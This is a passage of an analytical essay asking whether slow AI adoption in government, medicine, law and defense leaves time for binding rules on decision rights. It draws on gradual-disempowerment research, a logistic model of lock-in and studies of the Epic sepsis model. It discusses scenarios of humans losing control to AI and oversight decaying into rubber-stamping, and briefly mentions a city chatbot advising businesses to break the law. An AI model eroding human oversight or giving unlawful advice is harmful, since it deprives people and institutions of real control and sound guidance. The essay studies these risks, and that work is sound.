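# Whether slow adoption in government, medicine, law and defense leaves time to set rules for AI decisions

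## The argument that slow sectors have time

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The same six researchers published a peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Most earlier writers on AI catastrophe imagined a system that seizes power quickly, against the will of the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could end up just as powerless without any seizure or plot, because each small transfer looked sensible to whoever made it.

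They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and suing, and partly because institutions depend on human labour and thought. Nobody had to design the influence that this dependence gives people, and it is easy to overlook because no society has been without it. If AI systems come to do most of the work, people lose that influence, and their deliberate steering probably weakens too, because voters and workers have less to withhold. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on politics and persuasion, which makes the state a less reliable safeguard than it might seem. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. The authors consider that condition effectively irreversible, but they think it is still possible to intervene.

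On this account, a government that depends on taxes from AI-run firms has less reason to keep its citizens productive and fairly content than one that depends on taxes from those citizens. A ruler who needs soldiers and police has to consider that they might refuse an order, but that risk shrinks as machines replace them. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is, leaving people sovereign only in name. States also compete with one another, so a government that keeps its slower human procedures may fear falling behind.

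The researcher Tom Davidson questions this picture in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds it convincing only if AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, or if a few people end up with the power that everyone else lost. He doubts that heads of state and company bosses with truthful AI advisers would let themselves be sidelined. But whether leaders keep control may make little difference to most citizens, who lose influence either way if no human really considers their benefits claim, prison sentence or medical treatment.

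Those examples come from government, medicine, law and defense, where timing matters most. Officials, doctors, judges and officers decide who receives money or treatment, who goes to prison and whom an army may kill. They also work under licences, liability, procurement rules and rights of appeal, all of which slow the adoption of new technology. Such obstacles, along with habits and professional norms, are called institutional friction. Some sceptics are reassured because they think this friction slows AI in the sectors where losing human control would do the most damage, leaving time to decide which decisions to hand over.

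### Delegation, decision rights, binding rules and lock-in

Delegation here means that an AI system's output in practice settles a decision that a person used to make. Suppose a letting agent used to read every rental application and now accepts whichever applicant the screening software ranks first. The agent still signs the lease, but the software's ranking determines who gets the tenancy. Delegation can therefore happen while a person still signs off, and an organization can buy software without delegating decisions to it.

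Decision rights are the rules for who may make, approve, overrule or appeal a decision. In a school, the teacher sets a grade, the head of department may change it and the student may appeal. These rights can be assigned separately. The school could let software propose the first grade and have a person decide appeals or, much more unusually, have a person propose the grade and software decide appeals.

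A binding rule is a law, regulation, court rule or enforceable professional duty, as opposed to advice. Drivers can be fined for exceeding the speed limit, for example, but in many places ignoring the recommended speed on a sign before a bend is not in itself an offence. Many AI policies are like the recommended speed. The governance lag is the time between the first real use of a technology and the date a binding rule for it takes effect.

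Lock-in occurs when taking a decision back from a system would require more money or effort than the institution is able or willing to spend. A company that moves its bookkeeping to an outside service and lets its bookkeepers go can cancel the contract at any time. By the second or third year, though, no one at the company knows how to close the monthly accounts, and the money for bookkeepers' salaries has gone elsewhere in the budget. This kind of lock-in needs no technical barrier, and its start is rarely easy to date.

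### Five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction from the writings of people who hold parts of it. No single author states the whole argument in this form.

1. Institutional friction delays delegation to AI in government, medicine, law and defense.
2. Institutions in these sectors are able to write rules on decision rights within the delay.
3. They will use the delay to write them.
4. The rules will bind in practice.
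5. Lock-in does not come before the rules.

If all five premises hold, people will have settled which decisions stay with people before dependence on AI becomes hard to undo. Because the argument needs every premise, it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, since an institution competent enough to write a good rule is also more likely to enforce it, and that would make the chance higher.

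The premise that friction will delay the delegation of decisions to AI comes mainly from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades, and they predict that it will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They have kept this view even though capabilities have advanced a great deal since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

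The premise would be false if something overrode the friction, such as an order from above, a subsidy, an emergency, or a system so much better than its users that refusing it became indefensible. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so anyone who extends the premise to armies would need to argue for that separately.

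Kulveit and colleagues can accept that friction exists today, since they claim that competition gradually weakens it. Delegation can also bypass friction. Procurement rules slow an agency's purchase of software but do little to stop a clerk from pasting a file into a chatbot. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) lists such unapproved use, known as shadow AI, among the problems that no existing governance framework covers in enough operational detail for public bodies.

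Surveys of AI use are of little help in judging whether slow sectors have time to set rules, because they don't measure how many decisions people delegate. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, self-reported use of generative AI reached 62% in May 2026, though only a quarter of users reported using it every day. Such figures include a judge who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but delegates no decision, and may leave out a caseworker who accepts every score from a ten-year-old risk formula.

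**Institutions can write the rules in time.** Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we can and must regulate" consequential uses of AI as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading. They also point to about 700 AI-related bills in US state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed, and to existing law that covers high-risk sectors with or without AI. The Flash Crash suggests that institutions can write such rules, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so in time, because the curbs came after the crash. The remedy was also unusually easy, since an exchange can stop trading for a few minutes and resume, whereas a welfare office cannot pause its payments while it rehires the people who used to assess claims.

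The argument fails if the necessary rules take longer to build than the delay lasts. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), a formal analysis of how governments adopt AI, takes roughly this position. The gains from automating administration arrive quickly, but the protections need statutory authority, independent staff and money, a separation of duties, and somebody able to detect abuse and remedy it. On this analysis, even a government acting in good faith may expand its use of AI before it builds the protections. The analysis is theoretical and gives no measured dates, but its list of requirements is useful because a bill can pass without most of them.

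In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argues that civic institutions are strong because they can evolve while keeping their legitimacy, and that AI erodes the institutions themselves. If he is right, the ability to write rules shrinks during the delay. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, since they call institutions a source of stability and say in the same sentence that institutions need serious reforms.

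The argument assumes that people will use the time they have to set rules. Davidson asks whether people could simply respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. He notes that with a coup or an AI takeover, it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. A gradual process gives people time to understand it, stronger reasons to act as it gets worse, and AI tools to help them. He thinks coordination "isn't too hard" because governments can regulate companies and there are few leading AI companies and few leading states.

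The sociologist's version of this argument is that people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that increases the danger and omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. He writes that they depict a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Public backlash in many countries severely limited nuclear power, an example that Narayanan and Kapoor mention and that supports his objection. But Jedlička's list of social mechanisms also includes path dependence and lock-in, and he expects futures that branch and reverse. He gives grounds to expect a reaction, but much weaker grounds to expect that it will come early or take the form of sensible rules on decision rights.

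The premise is false if institutions wait for a scandal before setting rules. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* describes protections as often arriving only after visible failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators were slow to act on social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. The harms of quietly delegating decisions to AI in a benefits office seem similarly hard to trace, unlike those of a plane crash. Kulveit and colleagues would add that firms that gain from delegation will lobby for more of it.

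Some critics doubt that institutions should hurry. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the common view that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking "often wrong". This dispute reflects the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unknown. A rule made in time may do little good if it keeps the wrong decisions with people. Davidson raises a related objection to the goal, since handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be a great improvement on selfish or incompetent officials. The argument that slow sectors have time is compatible with this objection, because rules on decision rights may assign a decision to a machine, as long as somebody chooses to do so while the choice is still open.

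The argument assumes that the rules will bind. That would be false if human oversight of AI became a formality, like royal assent, which every act of the British Parliament needs and no monarch has refused since 1708. Even the optimists are wary of the most popular rule, that a person must approve every AI output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most settings this requirement will either turn the person into a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. They favor audits, live monitoring, limits on what a system may access, automatic stops, and designs that keep actions reversible.

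Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic and regard oversight mandates as mostly "stopgaps", which firms have an incentive to circumvent. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes how oversight could fail even without bad faith, through what it calls "authority paralysis". People hold oversight roles without clear power to decide, and fear of liability and overlapping duties keep them from acting, so adding rules can reduce control. This hypothesis is untested and should not be given too much weight. The disagreement is also partly about which kind of rule is meant. A power to switch a system off, backed by staff and a budget, is harder to evade than a mandatory signature, which can easily become a formality, but it is also harder to establish.

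The argument assumes that institutions will not become locked in to AI systems before rules are set. Davidson's plan to respond later depends most directly on this premise, because understanding a problem perfectly in ten years won't help if it has become too expensive to fix. The premise would be false if skills, budgets and records moved to the new systems before the law adapted to them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how that could happen in a world that already has artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Institutions prioritise visible crises over slow structural risks. They come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, and each bypass leaves them with fewer people able to deliberate. Below some threshold, rebuilding that capacity would have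 to compete for funding with systems that already work well, and no institution acting on its ordinary incentives makes that investment. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to this threshold in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with the standard ones, such as registers through which people can contest decisions.

Sahoo chose the equations and parameters that produce these figures, and no institution supplied the data. Taken at face value, the figures leave 15 years, which is enough time to pass many laws. Sahoo is pessimistic about whether the rules would bind, because the usual safeguards need capable people to operate them and the process removes those people.

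### The margin between lock-in and the rule

The premises about time depend on how the date of lock-in compares with the date a binding rule takes effect. The *margin* is the first date minus the second, so it is positive when the rule comes first.

To put numbers on it, let *s* be the share of some class of decisions that an institution has delegated, and suppose that it follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that diffusion studies often use:

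$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s\,(1-s)$$

Growth is slow at first because few offices have the system, fast in the middle, and slow again when few are left to adopt it. On this curve the odds, *s*/(1−*s*), grow exponentially at rate *k*. The odds are 1 to 99 at a share of 1% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so going from 1% to 50% means growing the odds 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/*k* years, or about 4.6/*k*.

With *k* = 0.5 a year, the share takes 9.2 years to go from 1% to 50%. With *k* = 1.5, it takes 3.1 years. Suppose that lock-in happens at 50% and that setting a rule takes five years, starting when the share is 1%. The rule then arrives 4.2 years before lock-in in the slow case and 1.9 years after it in the fast one. It arrives before lock-in only if *k* is below about 0.92. All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *k* for sentencing or drug orders, and the 50% threshold was chosen for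 convenience.

Because the inputs are guesses, it helps to see which of them matter.

| Assumption | Margin if *k* = 0.5 | Margin if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in at 50%, rule after 5 years | +4.2 years | −1.9 years |
| Lock-in at 20%, rule after 5 years | +1.4 years | −2.9 years |
| Lock-in at 80%, rule after 5 years | +7.0 years | −1.0 year |
| Lock-in at 50%, five years of rule-making begin at a 10% share | −0.6 years | −3.5 years |

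The exact point of lock-in matters a lot when delegation spreads slowly but hardly matters when it spreads fast, because a fast curve crosses the whole middle range in a couple of years. The last row weakens the case for responding as problems emerge. If nobody starts work on a rule until machines make one decision in ten, the slow sector has already used up 4.8 years, and its margin falls from comfortable to slightly negative.

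Friction also slows the writing of rules. Slow-moving legal systems and institutional structures shape both how institutions adopt AI and how they respond to it, according to an article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security. The hearings, consultations and budget cycles that delay a purchase tend to delay a regulation too. If friction triples both times in the fast case, delegation takes 9.2 years, as in the slow case, but the rule takes 15, and the margin falls from −1.9 to −5.8 years. Friction that lengthens both times by the same factor can never make a late rule early. It helps only if it slows delegation more than rule-making, so an optimist must show both that a sector adopts AI slowly and that its rule-making is slowed less. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* uses the term "speed asymmetry" for the gap between how fast public bodies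 adopt AI and how fast they reform their governance, and treats it as the factor that amplifies every other failure in its typology.

Two simplifications in the model probably make it overestimate the time available to set rules. It uses the date in the statute, but a rule may not change what people do until well after that. It also uses a smooth curve, which assumes that offices join one by one, each making its own choice. A minister who orders every office onto the same system can raise adoption from 2% to 60% within a budget year, and a growth rate estimated from the slow years before the order would not have predicted the jump.

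## What slows adoption in government, medicine, law and defense

In the logistic model, whether a rule arrives in time depends heavily on *k*, the rate at which delegation spreads. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the best-known reasons to expect a low rate where mistakes have serious consequences. It separates four things that people often group together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require changes to organizations, norms and laws.

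Different things limit the speed of each stage. A lab can improve a method in months, but product developers learn from how people use the product, and they have to go slowly where errors hurt people. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly each round could expand. Organizations then have to change how they work. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines.

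For high-stakes decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few variables. None used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. In April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation.

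This is good evidence that these fields adopt new methods late, but much weaker evidence that they are late to delegate decisions. A judge who always follows a 1990s risk formula has delegated the decision as fully as one who always follows a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say these applications have proliferated.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory. The large advances since then therefore don't refute it, and only evidence about how AI is used could. The paper also acknowledges that if the theory is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

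By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had shifted their emphasis somewhat. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace, and they grant that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they criticize those who treat existing procedures as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice, and they want to find out whether drug testing can be made faster. They are among the leading theorists of friction, and they would like to remove part of it. That may well be good policy, but it would increase *k* if they succeeded.

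### The Epic sepsis model

Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Every 15 minutes it calculated a risk score for each patient, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score was high.

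*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked those scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The program missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

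The program also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could most plausibly have helped in these cases, which made up one in every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The study also covered only one site, Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

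Narayanan and Kapoor blame an error that is hard to catch in complex models. The sepsis program used whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe them when they already suspect sepsis, so this input improves the results on old records but is of little use on the ward. The explanation is plausible, but the model was not especially complex. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which is close to the older, simple statistical methods that Narayanan and Kapoor found in most high-stakes uses.

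Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version beat the first at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so false alarms were still common.

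The adoption figures in the same study count against the view that safety-critical uses spread slowly. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, though nobody had yet published an outside test of it across several health systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to see a system work reliably in less critical settings before they give it access to consequential decisions, but hospitals adopted both versions without waiting for that.

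More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version three years after its replacement came out. Friction evidently delays the removal of a poor system as well as the arrival of a new one. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions without alerting anyone, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. This suggests how quickly a tool can become hard to turn off, though the hospitals weren't locked in, since they did switch versions.

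A defender of the first premise can fairly answer that hospitals adopted the sepsis model quickly but delegated little to it. An alert prompts a doctor or nurse to look at a patient, and when most alerts are false, staff have good reason to use their own judgment. That seems right for this model, but the model's inaccuracy discouraged delegation, and a more accurate model would not provide that protection.

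### Five kinds of friction

Friction delays AI by different amounts depending on how the AI enters an institution. A staff member can open a chatbot, a supplier can add a feature to software the institution already has, or the institution can formally buy a system that acts on its own. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Friction | Staff member opens a chatbot | Supplier adds a feature | Institution buys an autonomous system |
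|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Very weak | Depends on the feature's purpose | Strong in medicine, patchy elsewhere |
| Liability | Weak if nobody learns of the use | Moderate | Strong where victims can sue |
| Procurement and security clearance | Weak, except on closed networks | Weak | Strong |
| Reorganization of work | Very weak | Delays useful operation more than installation | Strong |
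| Professional norms | Moderate for open use, weak for private use | Weak once the feature is the default | Strong |

**Prior approval** means that a regulator must clear a product before anyone may sell or use it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many medical devices. Much of the delay comes from gathering evidence, because a better model does not make patients fall ill or recover any faster. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She compares medicine with housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have had the technology to do better for decades. She attributes the housing problem to political will, which could also weaken prior approval, since a legislature can relax an approval rule whenever it likes.

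Regulators also approve a product for an intended purpose. The need for approval can stop a hospital from installing a system that adjusts drug doses by itself, but it does little to stop a doctor from typing symptoms into a general chatbot. US law exempts some software from device review if it only advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice. Courts and welfare offices mostly have no equivalent of a drug regulator.

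**Liability** slows adoption because nobody wants to be the legal test case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI, and they think clearer rules can speed adoption. Their example is small drones, whose use grew rapidly after the US aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016. A formal purchase involves a contract that raises liability concerns for lawyers, whereas if a doctor uses a chatbot privately, its error may look like the doctor's own.

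The threat of lawsuits slows adoption very unevenly across the four sectors. Patients can sue hospitals, and clients can sue law firms. But US judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, and the federal government is immune from many claims over policy choices and combat.

**Procurement and security clearance** delay formal purchases because a public body usually has to specify what it needs, invite bids and check that the product is safe for its data. A feature added under an existing contract can skip most of these steps. Jercich describes the sepsis model as part of Epic's health record software, so a hospital that already had the software did not need to find a new supplier. Using a chatbot on a personal phone avoids procurement altogether. Defense is the main exception, since classified networks have no connection to the public internet and secure rooms ban personal phones.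 Even there, one central purchase can make a product available to a great many users at once.

The need to **reorganize work** slows adoption, as it did with electricity. Hospital staff have to respond to sepsis alerts, for example, and Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest team meetings or checks by bedside nurses to sort real cases from false alarms. The risk score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across their four sites, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is not written down, so each organization may have to learn the same lessons separately. Some institutions barely reorganize at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Guide*.

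**Professional norms** are a profession's ideas about what its members should do themselves. They are hard to measure, and they probably matter most for work without an agreed right answer. Lawyers can easily check whether software has sorted requests by area of law. They can reasonably disagree about whether it has drafted a good court filing, which makes it hard for the profession to decide that the software is ready. But norms rely partly on colleagues noticing when someone breaks them, and colleagues are unlikely to notice private use of a chatbot.

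Adoption is therefore slowed most when an institution openly buys an autonomous system. AI features and chatbots can come to settle decisions without anyone officially choosing to delegate them, so their use is a better guide to how much time these sectors have.

### Objections from speed and unapproved use

Electrification required new buildings, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that smartphones, search and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, are therefore better comparisons than electricity or the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people need time to change their habits even when a product is free and instantly available. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

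That survey is now old, and the critic also objects in the reply that surveys of adults leave out use by companies through their own software. Such surveys could miss a benefits office that routes every claim through a model without any caseworker opening a chatbot. The critic still accepts that institutions are slow, but says this "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". The time available to write rules depends on how fast institutions move, so the critic concedes much of the first premise, at least for now.

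A more troubling objection is that AI can do the integration work that used to be slow. According to the same reply, some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. AI companies also help customers directly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Guide* describes OpenAI engineers working with farmers and the machinery maker John Deere on pesticide advice.

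This would shorten some delays a lot and others hardly at all. Suppose a hospital needs 30 months to introduce a system, including 12 for technical integration. If AI cuts those 12 months to one, the project still takes 19 months, because the trials, contract talks and staff training remain. To make adoption fast, AI would have to speed those up too, or persuade the people in charge to skip them.

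Workers can also use AI tools without approval. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which supplies hospitals with information and software, commissioned a survey of more than 500 US health care workers in December 2025, half of them administrators and half care providers. In the survey, 17% said they had used unapproved AI tools at work, and 45% of the providers who had used them said their main reason was a faster workflow. Of all respondents, 40% had come across such tools in their workplace. About one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care, according to the market research firm EMARKETER.

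Wolters Kluwer sells approved alternatives, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved ones. But people tend to underreport breaking rules, so the true share could be higher than 17%. Formal adoption looked cautious at about the same time. EMARKETER cites an August 2025 survey in which only 10% of health care executives said they were pursuing AI aggressively, while about 80% were just beginning or cautiously evaluating tools. These numbers cover only medicine, and law, government and defense may well differ.

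Personal use of a chatbot can amount to delegation even though the institution has given the chatbot no formal authority and the doctor remains responsible. Delegation depends on what settles the decision in practice. If a doctor asks a chatbot which of two drugs to give and always follows the answer, the chatbot settles the choice, whatever the hospital's policy, but it usually doesn't if she is checking a dose she has already worked out. The survey does not distinguish between these cases, so one in ten is better read as a rough upper limit on admitted delegation through unapproved tools in patient care than as an estimate of it.

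The reply is more convincing on lock-in. A hospital that has not dismissed anyone or rebuilt its procedures around a chatbot can stop using it fairly easily, although doctors who have relied on it for years may have lost some skill. The main harm to rule-making is that the people writing the rules can't see how much chatbots are being used. They may believe they are starting at a 1% share when the true figure is closer to 10%.

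Slow official adoption may encourage informal use. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people turn to chatbots for help with complicated tax and welfare rules because governments have been slow to offer that help themselves. They warn that governments that move too slowly may leave basic functions to less accountable private companies. New York City made the opposite mistake when it launched a chatbot after evidently inadequate testing, and the chatbot told businesses to break the law.

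### When liability speeds adoption

Liability can also push institutions to adopt a technology. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient's lawyer could someday make the same argument about a hospital that had no AI to check its scans.

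US courts have usually been more deferential to doctors, judging them largely by what competent colleagues do. Liability therefore discourages doctors from relying on AI before their colleagues do, because departing from custom is a legal risk. Once most colleagues use AI, that risk shifts to the doctors who refuse it, giving them a reason to adopt it.

In the logistic model, this means *k* rises partway up the curve. Suppose *k* is 0.5 a year until AI settles 20% of some class of decisions, and 1.5 after that. The share then goes from 1% to 50% in 7.3 years instead of 9.2. If lock-in happens at 50% and the rule takes five years, the margin shrinks from 4.2 years to 2.3. If work on the rule starts only when the share reaches 10%, the margin goes from −0.6 years to −2.5. The 20% threshold is invented, but with any such acceleration, people who estimated the time available from the slow early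 years would overestimate it.

Legal pressure to use a system could become pressure to obey it. A doctor who overrules an accurate system and turns out to be wrong leaves a record of the disagreement, while one who follows it can point to its good results. At the threshold that Wong, Currey and colleagues tested, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged by the current sepsis model, depending on the site, did not have sepsis, so ignoring an alert is fairly easy to defend. It would be much harder to defend if nine in ten flagged patients had sepsis. Liability would then encourage delegation just as the system became good enough to make it tempting, mainly in hospitals and law firms. Judges, benefits officials and military commanders have much less to fear from a lawsuit, whether they use AI or refuse it.

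## When human approval stops being a human decision

When a system is accurate, a doctor who always follows it signs the same prescriptions as a doctor who checks every dose. Signatures don't measure how much doctors have delegated to the system, so the logistic model's share *s* needs a definition that an auditor could apply.

Suppose a caseworker decided each claim twice, once from the full file without the AI's output and once with it. On some claims, her own decision would differ from the AI's. Let *d*, the deference rate, be the share of those disagreements in which the AI's output prevails. If *d* is 0, she makes the decisions, however often she happens to agree with the software. If *d* is 1, the software makes them. If an office uses AI on a share *u* of its decisions, the share it has delegated is roughly

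$$s = u \times d$$

If an office uses AI on 80% of claims (*u*) and its staff defer to the AI in 60% of disagreements (*d*), it has delegated about 48% of its decisions (*u* × *d*). Adoption surveys measure *u* at best. The formula also assumes that staff would have deferred just as often on the claims where they agreed with the AI, had it disagreed with them, which is hard to check. A high *d* isn't necessarily bad, since the AI may be right.

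### A scale from drafting to no review

The person who signs a decision has formal authority over it, but someone else, or an AI system, may settle it in practice and so hold effective authority. This can happen at any level of human involvement.

| Level | What the person does | How the AI could settle the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | Writes the final version | The person keeps the draft's conclusion |
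| AI recommends | Weighs the advice and decides | The person always follows the advice |
| Person approves each output | Accepts or blocks it before it takes effect | The person approves without examining the case |
| Person reviews afterwards | Corrects errors | The output stands until someone corrects it |
| Person checks samples | Examines a fraction of cases | The output stands in every unchecked case |
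| Nobody checks | Nothing, unless somebody complains | The output always stands |

At the last three levels, the institution has deliberately delegated the decision, and a contract or policy records the date. Utah's AI prescribing program, for example, plans to move down the scale in three review phases. At the first three levels, delegation depends on how people behave, so it can happen without anyone recording a date. The same difficulty affects legal tests such as whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, or whether people exercise judgment over the use of force.

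AI agents also make the levels harder to tell apart. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials describes systems that plan their own steps while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. An official who approves an agent's final result may never see the choices that led to it.

A low override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, is the most obvious sign of delegation. But Sánchez (2026) warns in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, that a rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow with no room to disagree. The override rate equals the share of outputs staff disagree with, multiplied by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of those disagreements in which they defer. Staff who privately disagree with 10% of outputs and defer nine times in ten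 override 1%, the same rate as staff who disagree with only 1% and never defer.

Minutes per review are a better measure of whether a person is still making the decision. An official who approves 140 files in a seven-hour day spends three minutes on each, and if a file takes 20 minutes to read, she can't be reading them in full. It also matters whether reviewers can see what the AI left out, and whether anyone in the office could still do the work without it.

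### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that rulers can lose effective authority while keeping every formal power, and takes the main examples from imperial China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to take all executive power himself. No emperor could read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries came to attach a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but rejecting one meant working out the answer himself, so in practice the secretary's draft became the decision. Niu expects the same to happen with fluent AI drafts, because checking one properly means repeating the work it was supposed to save.

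Controlling which documents reach an official, and in what order, can have a similar effect. At the Tang court, the eunuchs who carried documents gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. If news of a famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, it couldn't affect his decision. Many AI systems now search an archive, score each document for its similarity to the question and pass on only the top few. The official sees neither the other documents nor the reasons for their low scores. She may agree with the AI's conclusion only because it chose her evidence, which is why the definition of *d* refers to the full file.

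Hongwu's Ming reform reserved every decision for one person, and it failed because the workload was too great. Rules meant to protect human decisions could fail for the same reason.

Niu's modern cases are less clear. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as likely fraud. Case officers could formally review each file, but Niu writes that a flag created a presumption of guilt that was practically impossible to overcome. Rigid enforcement rules and weak remedies also contributed to the resulting scandal, so officials might have treated many families harshly even without the algorithm.

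The statistical evidence is weak. Niu studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 (80 country-years) and found that putting more public services online was followed by fewer publicly reported AI failures. When a country's score on the UN's 0-to-1 index of online services rose by 0.1, the chance of any recorded incident the next year was about 10 percentage points lower, with a standard error half that size. A second test reaches the usual threshold for significance, but only six countries contribute to it.

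Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish hidden failures from fewer failures. More fundamentally, the outcome was any AI incident recorded in the country, whether or not a government was involved, and the data don't measure how officials review AI outputs. The statistics therefore provide almost no evidence about whether sign-off has become a formality. Experiments on individual decisions provide better evidence.

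### How often people defer to wrong advice

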